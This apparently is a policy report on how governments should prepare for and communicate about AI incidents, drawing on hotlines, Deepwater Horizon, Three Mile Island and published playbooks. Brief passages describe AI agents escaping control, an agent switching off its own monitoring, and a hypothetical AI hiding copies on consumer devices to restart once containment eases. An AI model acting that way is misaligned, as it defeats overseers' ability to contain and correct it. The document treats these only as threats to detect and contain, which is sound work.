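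Containing an AI agent can alarm a rival government. If the Pentagon disconnected networks to keep an agent out, foreign intelligence services would notice a drop in American military communications, which they might also expect before an attack. Uncertainty about further attacks made players in RAND's exercise more aggressive, and it could have the same effect on officials in Beijing or Moscow.

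### Rules for telling other countries

Governments have agreed several times to warn one another about dangerous accidents.

| Agreement | What a government must report | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems. Both apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. | Immediately |
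| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | An accident that has released or may release radioactive material across a border, in amounts that could matter for safety in another country | "Forthwith" |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | A health event that meets at least two of four tests: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it may spread to other countries, or it may lead to limits on travel or trade | Within 24 hours of an assessment, which may take up to 48 hours |

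The 1971 agreement fits an AI incident surprisingly well. Its clause on interference applies regardless of who or what caused it, so it would cover an AI agent that disturbed a warning radar. The agreement has no expiry date, but it binds only the United States and Russia and doesn't cover power grids.

It is hard to judge how well the two governments have kept the 1971 promise about accidents, because little is public. Their record with planned events is much better. A 1988 agreement requires them to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and Russia said it would keep giving notice even after it suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023. Under New START, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notices in standard formats through risk reduction centers staffed day and night.

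Governments wrote the 1986 convention after the Soviet Union failed to tell its neighbors about the Chernobyl disaster. Swedish nuclear workers detected the fallout on April 28, two days after the explosion, and Moscow confirmed the accident that evening. In 2011, Japan informed the International Atomic Energy Agency about trouble at Fukushima on the first day. But nobody reported the source of the radioactive ruthenium that drifted over Europe in the fall of 2017. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear plant, and Russia denied having had an accident. The levels in most of Europe were harmless, so a government could also argue that the convention did not apply, and the government with the most to hide is the first to judge whether it does.

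The health rules address this problem by letting the World Health Organization act on reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to confirm them. The government should give a first reply within 24 hours. The organization learned of the Covid cases in Wuhan from public sources on December 31, 2019, asked China about them on January 1, and got an answer on January 3. Governments also have a reason to stay silent. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries responded within days by banning flights from southern Africa.

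A telephone line between governments helps only if someone answers, and senior Chinese officials have not always answered American calls during crises. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials by phone for hours. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

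The Washington–Moscow hotline has worked more reliably, perhaps partly because its operators test it every hour. It began in 1963 as a text link, which gave each side time to translate and think. In 2013 the two countries extended the work of their risk reduction centers to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the centers to warn Russia against interfering in the US election.

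### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

According to Fudan University, American and Chinese leaders first agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Ford, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, 2026). President Trump and Xi revived the talks in May 2026 by agreeing to a new dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

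On September 20, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he kept the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal. Within a week, Trump and Xi agreed to a "bilateral communication channel". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American text covers "SI incidents" and the Chinese text covers "AI incidents". The two armed forces are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but China's one-page statement gave few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

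On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But as of November 17, neither government had announced who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what the other side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also summarizes Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, a technical event could still look like an attack.

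Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered only major operations.

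Even the broader version would not have prevented the mistake about the Chinese ship, because people were making the decisions and they had bad information. The incident channel is the more useful of the two agreements, because an American official could have used it to ask about the cargo. Its value depends on details the governments have not announced, and China's record with hotlines is a reason to settle them soon.

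### Agreements drafted in advance

Negotiators could write those details now. Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments draft before a crisis and bring into force once the crisis creates the political will. Governments would fix the scope and main duties in advance and could adapt other parts to the event. They could put off the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until they decided to adopt the text.

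The institute's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of a group of climate-warming gases. An American-led draft had existed for years, so countries could move fairly quickly once they were willing to agree. This supports drafting early, but the governments negotiating the amendment had months to work. In the first hours of an AI incident, officials could use only a text that both sides had already accepted and practiced.

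Chatham House also suggests joint teams of technical experts, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. Allies could help confirm an American account of an incident. China might not trust American allies either, so the draft should let each side name a few experts the other will accept.

A trigger for AI incidents could copy the health rules and ask four questions:

1. Is the agent active on computers outside its operator's control?
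2. Is there any doubt about whether its operator can stop it?
3. Has it reached networks in the other country?
4. Could the other country take its actions for a state's?

Answering yes to two of the questions would require a notice within a few hours. If a similar agreement had covered Australia, the Medicare breach would have qualified under the first and third questions. Nobody would first have to prove the cause or show that anyone had been hurt.

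A government might fear that such a notice would reveal a weakness or help a rival's spies. The rival could also send a false notice to cover a real attack. The agreement should therefore let a government leave out details that would help an attacker, and should not require the receiver to relax its defenses. These limits make a notice less convincing, as the calculation about denials showed, but governments are unlikely to accept an agreement without them.

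### A usable first message

Kennedy's October 28, 1962 reply to Khrushchev's complaint about the U-2 is a good model for preventing misreading. He admitted that the plane had crossed the Soviet border and explained where it had been going and why. He added that the pilot had called for help on an open radio channel, which the Soviets might have been able to confirm from their own recordings. He expressed regret and promised to prevent a recurrence.

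A first message about an AI agent could contain the following, with examples from an invented case:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is sending it, and how to check | "Duty officer, Washington. Confirm by calling the number on your list." |
| What happened, and when | "An AI agent entered a power company's network in your country at about 02:10 UTC." |
| What the sender knows about the cause | "Our government did not order this. A US company was testing the agent. We have not ruled out that somebody else was directing it." |
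| Whether it has stopped | "The company ended the run at 05:40 UTC. We do not yet know whether other copies exist." |
| Facts the receiver can check | "It used the three server addresses and two accounts listed below." |
| What the sender's armed forces are doing | "We have not raised our alert level. We are disconnecting some military networks as a precaution." |
| What the sender asks for | "Please isolate the affected machines and save their logs. Our technical contact is available now." |
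| When the next message will come | "We will write again at 08:00 UTC, even if we have nothing new." |

A government sending a message to another must be sure of every statement it makes about its own forces, because the other government is watching those forces and will notice a mistake. Before the message goes out, a military officer should check the calendar for missile tests, exercises and flights near the other country, and postpone any that could look threatening.

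The receiver also needs proof that the message is genuine. In November 2022, on the night a missile killed two people in Poland, Russian pranksters reached President Andrzej Duda by pretending to be the president of France. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*, the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of a workshop on nuclear crisis communications, reports that participants recommended cryptographic checks on every message. They also worried that attackers could disable the networks or satellites that carry the messages. An AI incident might disable them by accident, so the two sides need a backup that doesn't use the internet.

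The message should also ask for a reply from the receiver's military command center as well as its diplomats. In 1995, Norway's notice never reached the radar crew.

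## Relying on the company and informing the public

Much of what a government could tell its own public and Beijing about a stray AI agent would come from the company that built it. The company has the logs, the staff who understand the model and the controls that stop it. It may also have to pay for the damage, and the amount could depend on what is in its logs. Chatham House warns that governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they cannot see, and that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems fail.

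### An oil company inside the command

American officials faced this conflict of interest in 2010. On April 20, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from BP's Macondo well, 5,000 feet below the surface, for 87 days.

Under the US National Contingency Plan for oil spills, a Coast Guard officer directs the work, but the company responsible for the spill is part of the command, along with the federal and state governments. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, gives two reasons for including the company. The company usually knows its own equipment best, and it ultimately has to pay for the cleanup.

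BP ran the underwater robots and controlled the ships above the well, so it decided who got near the leak. In some parts of the command, a Coast Guard member reported to a BP employee. According to Legal Planet's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), the federal offshore regulator had at most four or five people in Houston to oversee BP's attempts to stop the flow, and one of them compared the job to standing in a hurricane.

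BP wanted the leak stopped as much as anyone did, but it had less reason to want it measured. The Clean Water Act set a penalty of up to $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 for gross negligence, before adjustment for inflation. Even at the lower rate, the difference between 5,000 and 60,000 barrels a day was worth $55 million a day. The official estimate rose as follows:

| Date in 2010 | Barrels a day | Source of the figure |
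|---|---|---|
| April 24 | Up to 1,000 | Apparently BP, which gave no supporting documents |
| April 28 | 5,000 | A one-page note by a government scientist, who called it very rough |
| May 27 | 12,000 to 25,000 | A new group of government and outside scientists |
| June 10 | 20,000 to 40,000 | The same group |
| June 15 | 35,000 to 60,000 | The group, and a team under Energy Secretary Steven Chu |
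| August 2 | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings taken as BP capped the well |

The commission's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, another draft staff paper, explains that outsiders made better estimates of the flow with less information. On May 1, the oceanographer Ian MacDonald used a Coast Guard map of the slick to estimate a flow of 26,500 barrels a day. On May 12, BP released 30 seconds of video of the leak, and within a day three scientists had produced figures far above 5,000. One of them, Steven Wereley, used software that tracks billows in the plume from frame to frame. After BP released video of another leak, he told Congress that the total was about 50,000 barrels a day.

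BP said that nobody could estimate the flow accurately. But in early May it had canceled a Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution project to measure it, saying that it needed to concentrate on a containment dome. Woods Hole finally took readings on May 31 and measured about 59,000 barrels a day. Chu's team had BP install a pressure sensor on June 13, and two days later the top of the official range was close to the actual flow.

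The government's final estimate was 4.9 million barrels in total. A later study led by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) used separate chemical measurements and got a very similar result. In 2015 a federal judge heard experts from both sides and put the total at 4 million. Even that averages about 46,000 barrels a day, nine times the figure officials had used for most of May.

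It is less clear how much harm the low figures did. Coast Guard officers insisted they had prepared for the worst case from the start, and their worst-case figures were close to the truth. The low estimates do seem to have hampered attempts to stop the flow, especially one in late May to force the oil back with heavy drilling mud. They also damaged public trust in the government. Officials kept saying they were preparing for the worst case but never told the public what it was. By May 27, 60 percent of adults thought the government was doing a poor job.

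The commission's staff accepted that the government needed BP's expertise, but suggested that officials supervise a company more closely wherever its interests differ from the public's, and that independent scientists measure the flow. The US Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010) puts more of the blame on the public and politicians for not understanding or accepting the company's legal role. But the public's suspicion was partly justified. In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to several crimes, including obstructing a congressional inquiry into the flow rate.

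The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, has a better arrangement. It lets manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers to an investigation, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and bars the companies from releasing findings themselves. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed a case with reporters.

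### Checking a developer's account

A government could adapt these arrangements for AI, starting with how evidence is preserved. After the oil spill, a BP engineer deleted text messages about the flow of oil even though the company had told him to keep his records, and he later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. AI logs can disappear without any bad intent, because companies routinely delete data to save space or protect privacy. The law should therefore require a company to stop all deletion as soon as it suspects a control incident. This requirement should cover the agent's instructions and logs, the exact version of the model, and staff messages about the event.

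The company could also send the government a cryptographic hash of each log within the hour. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. The hash would tell the government nothing about the log's contents, but the government could later use it to check whether anyone had altered the log. It could not use the hash to check whether the log was complete or accurate when the company made it.

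Officials also need experts at the developer's offices who already know its models. Chatham House proposes giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, since several of them already have testing agreements with developers. The experts should be able to read the logs themselves and attend the meetings where the company decides what to do. Many experts would be needed, since covering three posts day and night takes about 15 people, and an incident might involve several companies.

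Oil companies must name a person with full authority to start a cleanup, normally an executive with a duty to shareholders. The commission's staff mentioned a more ambitious idea, which they had not fully considered, of giving that authority to an independent person. An AI developer could likewise agree in advance on an outsider who may commit its staff and computers to a response. The outsider would have fewer conflicts of interest than an executive but would know the company less well, which could be dangerous in the first hour.

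Independent estimates are possible for AI incidents as well. Suppose officials want to know how many outside systems an agent has entered. The developer's logs give one list, and victims and security companies provide another. Ecologists use a simple formula to estimate animal populations from two such counts:

total ≈ (systems on the developer's list × systems on the outside list) / systems on both lists

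In an invented example, the developer finds 40 systems, outsiders find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The developer found 12 of the outsiders' 30 systems, or 40 percent, so it has probably found about 40 percent of all the systems. That puts the total at about 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two lists together contain 58 systems, which leaves about 42 that nobody has found. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. Conspicuous break-ins tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

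Employees may know about a problem before any of these checks reveal it. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious risks at frontier developers if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. The law probably would not have protected an OpenAI employee who wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, because the breach was far below its threshold for catastrophe. During a declared incident, the law should protect any employee or contractor who gives the response team accurate information, however small the harm so far.

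### What the companies are planning

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately working through what would happen politically after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

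According to Curi, the planning is mainly a race to educate members of Congress. The executives expect no regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that leaders would turn to after an incident. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The report relies largely on unnamed insiders and is about the political backlash, so the companies may have better plans for the emergency itself than it describes. At the end of 2024, Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI lacked detailed plans for incidents involving models already in use. The October 2026 practices now call for such plans from companies. Governments should ask to see them, including what each company intends to tell the public, because company and government press offices will be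 working at the same time in a crisis.

### Conflicting advice at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. That morning, Lieutenant Governor William Scranton relied on the plant operator's account and told reporters that everything was under control. In the afternoon, after learning the plant had released radioactive steam, he said the situation was more complex than the company had first led officials to believe.

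Two days later, a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above a vent at the plant. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's headquarters had just calculated that a release might produce the same dose rate at ground level. They took the reading as confirmation and advised the state to evacuate people nearby, and a local emergency director told radio listeners that an evacuation might be coming. The commission's chairman then told Governor Dick Thornburgh that no evacuation was necessary. Thornburgh advised people within 10 miles to stay indoors, and around midday he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

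That advice applied to a few thousand people, but a survey for the regulator estimated that about 144,000 left. Most cited confusing information as one reason. Some would have left anyway, because a damaged reactor is frightening even when officials explain it well. The radioactive releases were small. A presidential commission described "almost total confusion" in the emergency response and concluded that the main effect on health was mental stress.

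Communication improved after President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior official at the regulator, to speak for the government from the site. But the next day, staff at headquarters relied on a mistaken calculation and told reporters that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, while Denton said there was no immediate danger. A single spokesperson helps only if colleagues elsewhere stop giving the press their own assessments.

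### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an alert that warned of an incoming ballistic missile and ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". A warning officer at the state's emergency management agency had mistaken a drill for a real attack. US Pacific Command quickly established that there was no missile, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and the agency told the governor at 8:09.

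The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. MPR News (2018) reported that the governor did not share it until 8:24 and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password. The alert system that had sent the false warning to phones and televisions did not carry the correction until 8:45.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated, and its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* attributes the false alert to human error and inadequate safeguards. The recording that began the drill included the wording of a live alert as well as the word "exercise". Two shift supervisors had misunderstood each other, so the drill ran without enough supervision. One officer could send a missile alert without a colleague's confirmation, and the agency had not prepared a correction for the alert system. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False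 Hawaii Missile Alert*, the FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

Hawaii then began requiring two officers for every alert and wrote a template for corrections. An agency that prepares warnings about AI incidents should write a correction along with each warning, and anyone who can send the warning should be able to send the correction without asking permission.

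### The first public statement

A first statement about an AI incident has to say what officials know, what they do not know, what people should do and when the next statement will come. For an invented case, it might read:

> At 6:40 this morning, two hospitals in Columbus lost access to their patient records. An AI agent appears to have been involved. We do not yet know whether anybody was directing it or whether it has affected other organizations. Both emergency departments are open. If you have an appointment at either hospital today, call before you travel. You do not need to turn off your phone or computer. Nobody from the government will ask for your password. Our next update will be at 10 a.m., even if we have nothing new.

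Officials should also say what they have and haven't checked. On April 23, 2010, the Coast Guard's Rear Admiral Mary Landry told a television interviewer that no oil was leaking from the wellhead or from the pipe that had connected it to the rig. Nobody had inspected the whole pipe yet, and robots found two leaks in it within a day. The statement "We have checked the wellhead and will check the pipe tonight" would have remained true after the leaks were found. Similarly, if officials announce that they have found no other copies of an AI agent, the Statement means little unless they add whose computers they searched.

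Officials need to take the same care when they announce good news. In August 2010, the White House adviser Carol Browner said that more than three-quarters of the spilled oil was gone, but the government's figure included dispersed oil, some of which was still in the water.

It is harder to decide whether to publish a worst-case estimate. The commission's staff thought publishing one might have improved confidence in the oil spill response, but a frightening figure could also make people flee or empty their bank accounts. Officials should publish the estimate when people can do something useful with it, and say how likely they think the worst case is. They should not describe ongoing containment steps, because attackers will read the statement and an agent with web access might find it too.

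The lead agency should issue the public statement, and local emergency managers should repeat its advice. The company should not take part in the agency's press conferences. BP and the government held joint ones until late May 2010, which helped persuade people that BP was in charge. A developer still has to tell its customers which services have stopped, so it and the agency should exchange drafts and agree on when to publish, but neither should be able to veto the other's statement. Without an agreed time, the company might announce the incident first, as officials in Canberra worried OpenAI would do with the Medicare breach.

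### Showing that a message is genuine

Fake announcements were a problem before AI made it easy to fake convincing voices and video. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion within minutes, then recovered once people learned the report was false.

US emergency alerts already pass through a federal system that checks the sending agency's digital signature. This makes it hard for outsiders to send an alert, but it doesn't ensure that the alert is true. Hawaii's false alert came from an authorized sender. Most people also can't check a signature on a video or social media post. Newsrooms can, so officials should sign the full text of their statements and give broadcasters a number to call before they repeat anything surprising.

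For everyone else, the simplest protection is to publish the same short text at the same time on a government website that people already know, on the radio and on a recorded telephone line. An attacker would then have to fake several channels at once. Announcing the time of the next update also gives people a reason to doubt a message that arrives at any other time. Some urgent changes cannot wait for the next update, so officials should say from the start that any unscheduled instruction will also come through the emergency alert system. If the incident has disrupted the internet or mobile networks, local radio and police loudspeakers may be the only channels left, and their operators need the text and a separate way to confirm it.

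## Writing the playbook in advance

A duty officer can phone a developer at three in the morning only if somebody has already found the number. This sort of work is easy to do in advance but slow during an emergency. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked possible projects in AI security. They put incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important projects. Both judgments are reasonable, because a playbook takes little more than officials' time but will not stop a dangerous AI system by itself.

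*Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) recommends starting with a core team from the organizations that would respond. The team surveys the threats, sets objectives, develops possible courses of action, drafts the plan and then looks for ways it could fail. For an AI playbook, the team should include a developer, a cloud company and somebody who works night shifts at an incident desk. It should write one short entry for each trigger, because responders won't have time to read a long document in the first hour.

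### Triggers that do not wait for harm

The trigger comes first because the rest of the entry depends on it. It should be something a particular person can observe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These are sensible headings for researchers, but a duty officer cannot see scheming. Planners have to turn each indicator into an event the officer can see, such as a report that an agent switched off its own monitoring.

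*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Three kinds of event call for immediate international escalation, even without confirmed harm: an AI helps somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, a model's weights leave the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the model. The precedent is the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think such a trigger makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. For example, a developer whose weights have been stolen may never learn what the thief did with them. Under California's SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only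 after it has caused harm.

Their criteria also add small incidents together, as EU rules already require banks to do with computer failures that have the same root cause. AI companies disclosed their agents' escapes in 2026 largely case by case, and an official who scored each one separately could have rated them all as minor. A playbook might therefore treat three control incidents at one developer within 30 days as a single larger event if they share a cause.

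Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response and two for a lesser alert. The other three qualified for neither, including an alleged plot to use ricin and a credible warning that people had failed to pass on. Exercises like this are good for finding gaps in a rule, but they cannot show how many false alarms it would raise, because somebody had already considered every case an incident.

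### The rest of the entry

The next entry should list the lead and the deputy by post instead of by name, since people change jobs. It should let the deputy take over if the lead does not answer within ten minutes. The two should work in different buildings so that one outage does not cut off both.

Each pre-authorized action needs a condition, an official who may take it and an expiry time. CISA's emergency directives to federal civilian agencies are a good model. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes how CISA can demand action within hours or days but must use "the least intrusive means possible" for the "shortest period practicable". In 2024, CISA gave agencies two days to disconnect a remote-access product with a critical flaw. An expiry time matters most for shutdowns, because the break-even calculation depends on how quickly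 a mistaken shutdown ends.

Planners also have to decide what happens if an automatic shutdown mechanism itself breaks. Gruetzemacher wants the system to disconnect by default, which is right for a laboratory's test network. In an intensive care unit, disconnecting may be more dangerous than staying connected, so the default should depend on where the system is used.

Contact lists go out of date quickly. BP's 2009 response plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the local wildlife and named an expert who had died in 2005. Somebody should call every number on an AI contact list at night, perhaps once a month. If each person answers 70 percent of the time, calling three people will reach at least one about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.3³), assuming the same failure has not cut off all three phones.

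The entry needs a fallback channel because an agent inside the government's email could read or change the responders' messages. Staff should switch to telephones as soon as they suspect this, without waiting for an instruction that might arrive by email. American officials can get priority on crowded telephone networks through the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service, but they need an access code. Staff should keep printed copies of both the code and the playbook.

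Message drafts can be short. The desk needs one each for the developer, likely victims, other governments and the public, and a matching correction for each draft. Ministers should approve the wording beforehand, so that officials only have to fill in the blanks, which should always include the cause.

The entry ends with the conditions for standing down, which officials will otherwise have to invent when they are tired and under pressure to reopen everything. The obvious condition is a quiet period, but that is evidence only against a copy of the agent that stays active. If a live copy set off a monitor about once a day on average, at random moments, the chance of seven silent days would be e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. This calculation does not apply to a copy that is waiting, such as the AI Gruetzemacher describes, which hides pieces of itself on consumers' devices and restarts when the news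 suggests that people are relaxing containment. Nobody has seen this happen, but the possibility is a reason to lift measures in stages and to bring systems back in a restricted "safe mode" first.

### What to fix and what to leave to judgment

On August 5, 1949, a crew of firefighters parachuted into Mann Gulch, Montana. They expected a "10:00 fire", one they could control by ten the next morning, but the fire crossed the gulch and chased them uphill through dry grass. The foreman, Wag Dodge, told the men to drop their tools. He then lit a second fire in front of them, lay down in its ashes and called the others to join him, but none did. Thirteen men died, and only Dodge and two others survived, according to Psych Safety's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, which summarizes a paper by the organizational theorist Karl Weick.

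Weick's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) explains the disaster as a loss of understanding and of organization, each making the other worse. Weick lists four things that help a group to withstand such a shock:

- Improvisation, which Dodge managed brilliantly.
- A "virtual role system", in which each member can picture the whole team's work and take over a missing colleague's part.
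- An attitude of wisdom, meaning that people remember how little they may know about the situation.
- Respectful interaction, in which people report honestly and take one another's reports seriously.

Weick argues that Dodge's escape fire saved only Dodge because an order to walk into a fire made no sense to men who had never heard of such a thing. He was reinterpreting Norman Maclean's book about the disaster, and some of the men may not have heard the order above the noise. Planners can still learn from his account that some correct instructions in an AI incident will sound wrong. A technician who finds an agent on a hospital computer will want to wipe the machine, but the playbook may call for unplugging the network cable and leaving the machine running. The entry should give the reason in one sentence, and staff should hear that reason before an incident.

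Improvisation worked far better on the New York waterfront on September 11, 2001, when boat crews took half a million people off Manhattan in nine hours. The University of Delaware calls the evacuation a spontaneous volunteer effort. James Kendra, a disaster researcher at the university, and his colleagues spoke to 100 participants. In *Are we prepared for another 9-11?* (2011), he explains that mariners' ordinary work trains them to be ready for surprises, and that this training carried over to the evacuation.

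City officials had to improvise too. They evacuated their emergency operations center in 7 World Trade Center that morning, and the building collapsed in the afternoon. Within days they built a new center on a Hudson River pier that the city had reserved for a bioterrorism drill on September 12. Kendra and Wachtendorf, in *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, call planning the backbone of a response and say creativity lets people adapt it. Forewarning alone does not produce that ability. SSRC's *Strength of a City* contrasts New York with communities that had some warning of Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Seattle trade protests in 1999 but still could not mobilize.

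Skilled people could improvise some of the response to an AI incident. An engineer at a cloud company knows how to isolate a suspicious account, much as a ferry captain knows how to bring a boat alongside a crowded seawall. But the captain already has a boat and can see the people waiting, whereas the engineer cannot create a legal power or a trusted line to Beijing during the incident. Planners should therefore settle in advance whatever takes a long time to arrange or must be the same for everyone, and leave open whatever depends on facts that nobody has yet.

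| Fix in advance | Leave to the people on duty |
|---|---|
| Who leads, and who takes over if the lead does not answer | When the facts justify a different lead agency |
| Saving logs before anyone restarts a machine | Which systems to isolate first |
| Narrow containment steps that expire | Steps that would cut off many bystanders |
| Phone numbers, access codes and the second channel | Which outside experts to bring in |
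| What the public should do to stay safe | What to tell the public about the cause |

Officers should be free to depart even from the fixed parts, as Boston's air traffic controllers did on September 11, if they record why.

### Four proposals for a government plan

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to work out what the US government would need to handle an AI emergency. It considers three scenarios: AI research speeds up until a company loses control of its system, a foreign government steals a model's weights, and someone uses a publicly released model to design a biological weapon. Its recommendations include a hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, inspectors inside the companies, and a new emergency unit.

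If research were running out of control, Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt work on the dangerous system within 48 hours, secure its weights and assemble AI and national security experts. Assembling the experts requires only a list of names, but halting the work requires a legal power that the government may not clearly have, judging by the dispute over the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

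Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND in July 2025, are stronger on diagnosis. They found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and that there was no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and to track computing resources.

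CNAS would build on existing institutions. It recommends making NIST's AI center the lead agency for AI risks and giving it $59.2 million a year, compared with the $10 million to $20 million it received in fiscal year 2025. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* also distinguishes an incident playbook, which helps officials contain an event, from a policy playbook. The policy playbook lists the powers officials could use to change the rules quickly when a dangerous capability appears, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. After an incident, a review board with the power to demand evidence would investigate. The earlier board for cyber incidents lacked that power and completed only three investigations before the administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

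Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework deals only with catastrophic losses of control. It sorts responses into three classes:

| Class | What officials restrict |
|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility, such as one data center |
| 1 | Infrastructure that AI depends on, such as groups of data centers, networks or robots |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure in general, including power and industrial production |

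Officials would move to a higher class when the damage from the incident roughly equalled the damage the new restrictions would cause. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his plan leaves out detection and verification, says little about international coordination, and has unclear boundaries between the classes. A duty officer would therefore have a graded set of responses but no way to know when to start using them. He credits *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) with a more specific plan than earlier ones, and builds on its idea of sorting losses of control by type.

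| Proposal | Who would do most of the work | What planners still have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | A new emergency unit, with inspectors and a hotline | Legal authority for the first 48 hours |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers and governments together | The thresholds that they found missing |
| CNAS | NIST's AI center, CISA and a White House working group | Entries for incidents without an attacker |
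| Gruetzemacher | Automatic shutdowns for accidents, and senior officials for an AI that resists | Triggers, and a way to tell the two cases apart |

Wasil and colleagues want a new unit, while CNAS would strengthen existing bodies. CNAS has the better case for the next year or two. NIST's center has since written the October 2026 practices with the NSA and CISA, so they already have working relationships, and a new unit would spend its first months hiring. The hotline should go ahead even without a new unit, because a trained person reading OpenAI's email in September 2026 would have had a good chance of noticing that an AI agent had found the flaw in the Medicare portal.

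### Capability-based planning

These proposals start from a few imagined emergencies, and the real one will probably be different. In their August 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues borrow a method from defense planning to identify which abilities a government would need across many different futures, so that planning doesn't depend on any single forecast.

The planners first build a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat and described each with three yes-or-no questions, which gives eight combinations per class. They look for at least one scenario for each combination and prefer the most severe when several fit. This forces planners to consider cases they might not have thought of, such as an unintended cyber disaster.

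| Class of threat | The three questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is the AI in few hands or many? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun repeatedly improving itself? |
| Concentration of power | Did somebody intend it? Was that actor authorized to use the AI this way? Did the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Did somebody intend it? Was the actor authorized? Is the AI in few hands or many? |
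| AI and cyberattacks | Did somebody intend it? Is the AI in few hands or many? Did the AI act without human approval? |

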